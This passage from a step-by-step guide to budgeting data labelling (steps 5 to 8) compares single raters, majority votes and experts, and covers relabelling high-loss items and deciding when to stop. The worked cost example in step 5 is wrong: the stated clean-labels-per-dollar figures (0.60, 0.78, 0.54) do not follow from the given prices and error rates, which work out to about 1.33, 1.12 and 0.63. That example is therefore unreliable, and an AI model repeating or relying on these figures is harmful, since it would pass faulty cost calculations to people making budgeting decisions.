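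5. Divide the value of each option by its full cost, including the item. Suppose an item costs 50 cents, a rater who is wrong 20% of the time charges 10 cents, and an expert who is wrong 5% of the time charges a dollar. One label gives 0.60 clean labels per dollar, three votes give 0.78, and the expert gives 0.54, so three votes are the best buy. People often leave out the cost of the item, which here would make single labels look best. The formula also understates the benefit of repeated labels for models that memorise easily, so it is worth spending a small part of the budget on each of the two best options and comparing the results. If the choice is between groups of raters, train the intended model on a sample from each, since the most accurate group may not be the most useful to it.

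6. Keep back between a sixth and a third of the budget for relabelling, and spend it on the items with the largest loss at the best epoch. Relabelling random items wastes most of the money. Loss won't reveal mistakes that the model has already learned, so this step can't replace step 2.

7. Once there are 50 or more expert labels for training, train with and without the cheap ones and compare the results class by class. Where the cheap labels lower accuracy, try training on them first and on the expert labels afterwards, and drop them if that fails. Having already paid for them is a poor reason to keep them.

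8. Stop when the best option in a trial no longer improves accuracy by enough to justify its price. Make sure the trusted set is large enough to detect that improvement, because a gain of one point is invisible on 500 items. If the raters, the instructions or the kind of items change later, start again from step 1 with a fresh sample.
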